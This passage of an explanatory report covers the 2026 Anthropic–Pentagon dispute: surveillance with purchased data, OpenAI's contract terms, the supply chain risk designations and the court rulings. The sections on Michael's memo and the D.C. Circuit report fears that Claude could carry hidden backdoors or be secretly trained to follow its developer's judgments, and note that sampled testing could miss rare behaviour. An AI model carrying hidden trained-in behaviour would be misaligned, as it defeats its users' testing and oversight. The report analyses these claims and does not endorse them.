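Pentagon officials said repeatedly that they wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. If the law already prohibited the surveillance Anthropic feared, the company's restriction on it would be redundant. Government purchases of data are the best test of whether the law does so, because Amodei used them as his main example.

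Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to know who attended a protest outside an Army base. She buys a month of phone location records from a data broker. Each record gives a device number, a time and a place, but no name. She asks an AI model to pick out every device that was at the protest, find where each one spends the night, and match those addresses to property records, which gives her names. The model then adds purchased browsing histories and notes which of the people regularly meet. A team of analysts could do this for a dozen protesters, but the model can do it for all of them in an afternoon.

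The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. It did not rule on records that the government buys on the open market. Amodei wrote that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that the intelligence agencies themselves had acknowledged the privacy concerns.

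Other rules might still stop the analyst. For instance, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon refers to department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information. Curiosity about a protest would not meet that requirement, but a search for foreign agents among the protesters might, and the model would have to build much the same files on everyone to find them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directives.

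So existing law seems to forbid the crudest version of this project but allow a version with a better justification. Amodei was right on that narrow point. Michael replied that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, and that domestic surveillance is "not our business". His charge of inconsistency is fair, though an AI company cannot arrest anyone. His second point describes the Pentagon's intentions, which are a weaker protection than a legal ban. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

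For autonomous weapons the answer is simpler, because Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. Each of Anthropic's two restrictions therefore excluded something that an "any lawful use" clause would have permitted. This doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either use. But if it didn't, it was risking losing its most widely used classified model over a principle.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), where it claimed the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

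| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed, two excluded | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded until models are reliable enough | Excluded where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance excluded, even where legal | Deliberate surveillance excluded, including with bought data (added March 2) |
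| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff |

As written, the weapons clause adds little to existing policy, because that policy does not always require human control. OpenAI relied more on limiting the Pentagon to cloud access, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that loses its connection to jamming, but less obviously true of a weapon with a working data link, which could receive a target chosen by a model elsewhere.

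OpenAI also said its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text best supports this claim for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. For surveillance, it lists the governing statutes and "applicable" directives but does not exclude later amendments.

The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left the status of purchased data unclear. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The analyst in the example above could not use OpenAI's model for her project. However, the ban covers only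 intentional surveillance, so it would not apply if a model gathered more than its user meant to collect, which was one of Anthropic's worries.

The amendment is awkward for Hegseth because his department accepted a written limit on bought data the day before he signed Anthropic's formal designation. He could say that OpenAI had accepted lawful use as the general rule, and that the new language begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and so only restates them. But the added language would have been unnecessary if the law were already that clear.

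In a leaked memo to his staff about the deal, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had told the public as "straight up lies". Gizmodo's *Dario Amodei Is Reportedly Taking One More Stab at Making Nice* quotes him as saying Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity". He later apologized for the memo.

In its published defense, OpenAI said other companies had weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism fits Claude Gov, whose monitoring can't block a prompt or report to Anthropic. OpenAI says it can run and update its own checks on how the Pentagon uses its model, which would give it a better chance of noticing a breach. If the government does commit a breach, either company can only go to court or end the contract, and OpenAI expressly kept the right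 to terminate.

OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that," when speaking about military operations, according to a transcript that Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes from CNBC.

### Other suppliers, and who should set the rules

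On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight had agreed to "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Google had given up Project Maven in 2018, and its agreement shows how far the industry had moved since then.

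The list supports Hegseth's claim that other vendors would accept his terms. It is weaker evidence that those terms are wise, since any company considering refusal now knows what happened to Anthropic. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the other seven obtained written limits like OpenAI's.

Many people in the industry supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, from retired senior officers, and from a group that included the AI policy writer Dean Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These supporters did not necessarily believe that suppliers should set military policy. AFPI says it filed the only brief supporting the government in that court, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

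In an article quoted by Albergotti, a writer at *Lawfare*, a national security law publication, argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI and complained that they were instead emerging from "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO." This view combines Hegseth's point that elected officials should decide with Anthropic's that the law has gaps. Legislation would also bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose business to a less scrupulous competitor. Its weakness is that Congress passes its main defense bill only once a year, while the Pentagon updates its models in weeks.

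Congress has so far asked mostly for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Hegseth could therefore loosen the directive without a vote in Congress.

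## Whether refusing the terms made Anthropic a security risk

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. That afternoon, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

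That ban reached far beyond military work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, wrote in a March ruling excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that, for example, a company running its customer service chatbot on Claude could not be a defense contractor under the ban. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order, but Hegseth still had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled again in August.

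Civilian agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they covered all of the company's affiliates and products. The designations relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after lawmakers worried in 2010 that suppliers might put counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

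| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary may do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Exclude a supplier's products and services from the Pentagon's supply chain, including subcontracts |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard the challenge | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
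| Result | Illegal (August 27, 2026) | Upheld 2-1 (September 25, 2026); rehearing petition filed October 13 |

Neither statute lets the secretary ban a company from civilian agencies or from private business with defense contractors. The formal designations were therefore much narrower than the posts of February 27.

### Michael's memo and Anthropic's answer

The Pentagon's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Michael described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation.

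He also said the contract dispute had become a security threat because the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed a role in approving operations. The risk rose further, he said, when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and its leadership questioned how the military had used Claude.

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said the company hands over a finished model and, once that model is running on the Pentagon's systems, cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government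 offered no evidence against any of this.

The government then changed its argument. In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future model by secretly training it to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments.

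This second argument is harder to dismiss. Testers can try only a sample of prompts, so they could miss a behavior that appears in rare circumstances, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old model forever. But the same is true of every other developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company. Any buyer may drop a supplier for that reason, but the courts had to decide whether Hegseth could also label the supplier a threat to national security.

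The transition period also fits badly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, during a war with Iran. Replacing a model on classified networks takes time, so the delay may have been unavoidable, but it left the Pentagon relying on a company it had just called hostile.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case went on. The government had never applied that designation to an American company. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other suppliers.

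Lin's final ruling on August 27 went against the government on most claims. The most serious was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin relied on what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among the things that raised the risk. She also treated the timing as evidence, because the Pentagon had raised no such concern until the dispute became public.

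The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. Lin held that it had not proved this. She pointed out that the government's lawyers feared a poisoned model whatever the contract said, and concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms.

That inference is open to question. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting the terms. He also issued it two days before Amodei publicly refused, although Anthropic's views had been in the news since January. The timing fits punishment for refusing the terms at least as well as it fits punishment for the publicity. The language of the posts and the memo is better evidence for Lin's conclusion than the timing is.

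Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them first. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude is deployed, which Anthropic could have corrected in one meeting.

Lin read § 3252 as covering hidden acts such as sabotage and malicious code, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She also found procedural failures. The secretary must explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees did not do so. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

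### Did the government believe its own reason?

Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext. Part of her evidence was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. She also cited Michael's "very close" email of March 4, sent two days after he had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo.

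The email is the more damaging of the two, because the same official took both positions within days. The government's lawyers told Lin that the danger lay in how Anthropic might train its next model. That weakens the possible defense that a signed contract would have removed the danger, because a signature would have settled the contract terms but not how Anthropic trained its models.

Lin's other evidence was the government's interest in Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials on April 17. At about the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it. The government did not explain why it would work with a suspected saboteur. Still, the talks are weaker evidence than the email, because White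 House officials may have disagreed with Hegseth, and software that looks for security flaws carries different risks from a model that helps choose targets.

Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's case. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. AFPI's Joel Thayer agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's limits create for commanders. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" an answer when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

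### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the § 4713 designation separately. The 2018 law requires companies to file such challenges in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic asked that court to suspend the designation while the case was pending.

On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to stay the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They did not decide whether the designation was legal. They thought having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war would be worse than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." Their order, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described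 Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. That description became important later, when the court had to decide whether Hegseth had punished speech.

The judges clearly differed when they heard arguments on May 19. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

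On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

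Anthropic also presented evidence that it has no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over milder measures, such as checking each contractor's use of Claude individually.

They also rejected the constitutional claims. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term". They held that Anthropic could no longer show that any error in notice had harmed it, because the Pentagon had sent it the supporting material on March 19, the company had responded, and Hegseth had turned the company down on June 3.

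Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read "manipulate" in light of those terms to cover only subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

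The majority has a good textual point, because Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. But every developer shapes its models through training, often to make them refuse certain requests. On the majority's reading, all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers could meet the definition, and little except the secretary's judgment would separate the trusted ones from the rest. Henderson's reading avoids this problem, but under it § 4713 would not apply to a supplier that openly announced its next model would refuse military work. The Pentagon would have to find another way to keep that model out of its contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could do this.

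### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under laws with different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower wording of § 3252, but that her decision did not control its review of § 4713.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing Trump's ban at the agencies that had carried it out. It also sets aside Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, so a defense contractor can still use Claude for its own payroll, for example.

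The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, based largely on the same memo, yet Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to its refusal of the terms. Neither court's finding binds the other. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported in September that further appeals in both cases could take years.

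### What it has cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue "by multiple billions of dollars" and cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

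The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. But the injunction did not cover the § 4713 designation, which remained in effect throughout. The growth therefore suggests that this designation does much less damage than the wider boycott would have done, so the company's estimate of billions should not be read as the cost of the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

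Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professionals from openly discussing the technology's risks. Besides the briefs from retired senior officers and from OpenAI and Google employees, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the D.C. Circuit case lists support for Anthropic from 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. The retired officers had commanded the kind of operations that Hegseth said he was protecting.

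In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, citing a run of three major cases, beginning in 2018, in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch. When he wrote on November 20, the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.
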